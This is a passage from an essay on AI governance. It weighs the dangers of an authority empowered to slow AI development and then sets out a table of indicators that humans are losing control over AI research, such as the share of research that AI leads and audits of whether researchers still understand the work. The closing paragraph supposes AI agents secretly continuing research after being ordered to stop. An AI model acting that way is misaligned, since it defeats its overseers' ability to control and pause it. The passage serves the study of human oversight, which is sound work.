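The most serious objection is that an authority able to control technological progress would have dangerous power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules in their own favour. Chan and colleagues recognise the similar danger that a government might slow research at every company except one it favours. That company and its allies in government would then be in the same position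 as the owner in case D, even if the law's supporters had wanted only to prevent a race.

How dangerous the authority would be depends on what it could decide. A waiting period that applies automatically to every company gives officials little discretion. Amodei would also let an agency extend the wait. That would help if a model looked dangerous, but it would also let the agency hold back a company it disliked. Legislators could reduce this risk by requiring published reasons and a quick appeal to a court. Chan and colleagues also suggest safeguards for the government's own use of AI, including tools that help one branch check another and AI access for citizens who want to expose abuses. These measures would not make the authority harmless, but without an authority, the company that wins the race might have the same power with fewer restrictions.

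### Indicators of lost control over progress

A loss of control over progress would be easiest to recognise if people decided to slow down, their AI systems obeyed, and the overall pace stayed the same. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for automated research and its effects on human oversight, and recommends that companies, governments and independent groups start with neglected ones. The table combines such measures with others that follow from the working definition.

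| Indicator | Warning sign | Measured today? |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of decisions to slow down | The overall pace doesn't change | Not systematically |
| Pace of progress inside companies | It rises while their leaders say they want it to fall | By METR at Anthropic; OpenAI has published its perplexity scores |
| Share of research that AI leads | It keeps rising after people say they want to keep the work in human hands | By Anthropic, using its own models as judges |
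| People's understanding of the research | They approve steps that they can't explain | Not routinely |
| Delay before outsiders learn of an acceleration | It is longer than the time they need to respond | Only afterwards; about 13 months at Anthropic |
| Division of research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour | It suggests that progress would accelerate without more people or computers | Not in standard public reports |

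The indicator for people's understanding is the most useful one for case C, in which officials approve whatever an AI system recommends. *Comprehension Audits* discusses the idea that oversight becomes a formality once human understanding falls below a critical level. Nobody knows what that level is, but auditors could still ask researchers to explain a sample of recent decisions without help from AI, and record whether they do worse each year.

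No single indicator separates the two risks, because misbehaving systems could also make a decision to slow down fail. Anthropic's delay offers an early test. If the industry's pace doesn't fall in 2027, investigators would have to find out whether agents had secretly continued the work, which would be misbehaviour, or whether Anthropic's systems had stopped as ordered while its rivals took over its customers and staff, which would make the race the cause. A six-week delay at one company may be too small to detect in measurements as uncertain as METR's. A longer slowdown by several companies would be a much better test, but nobody has tried one.
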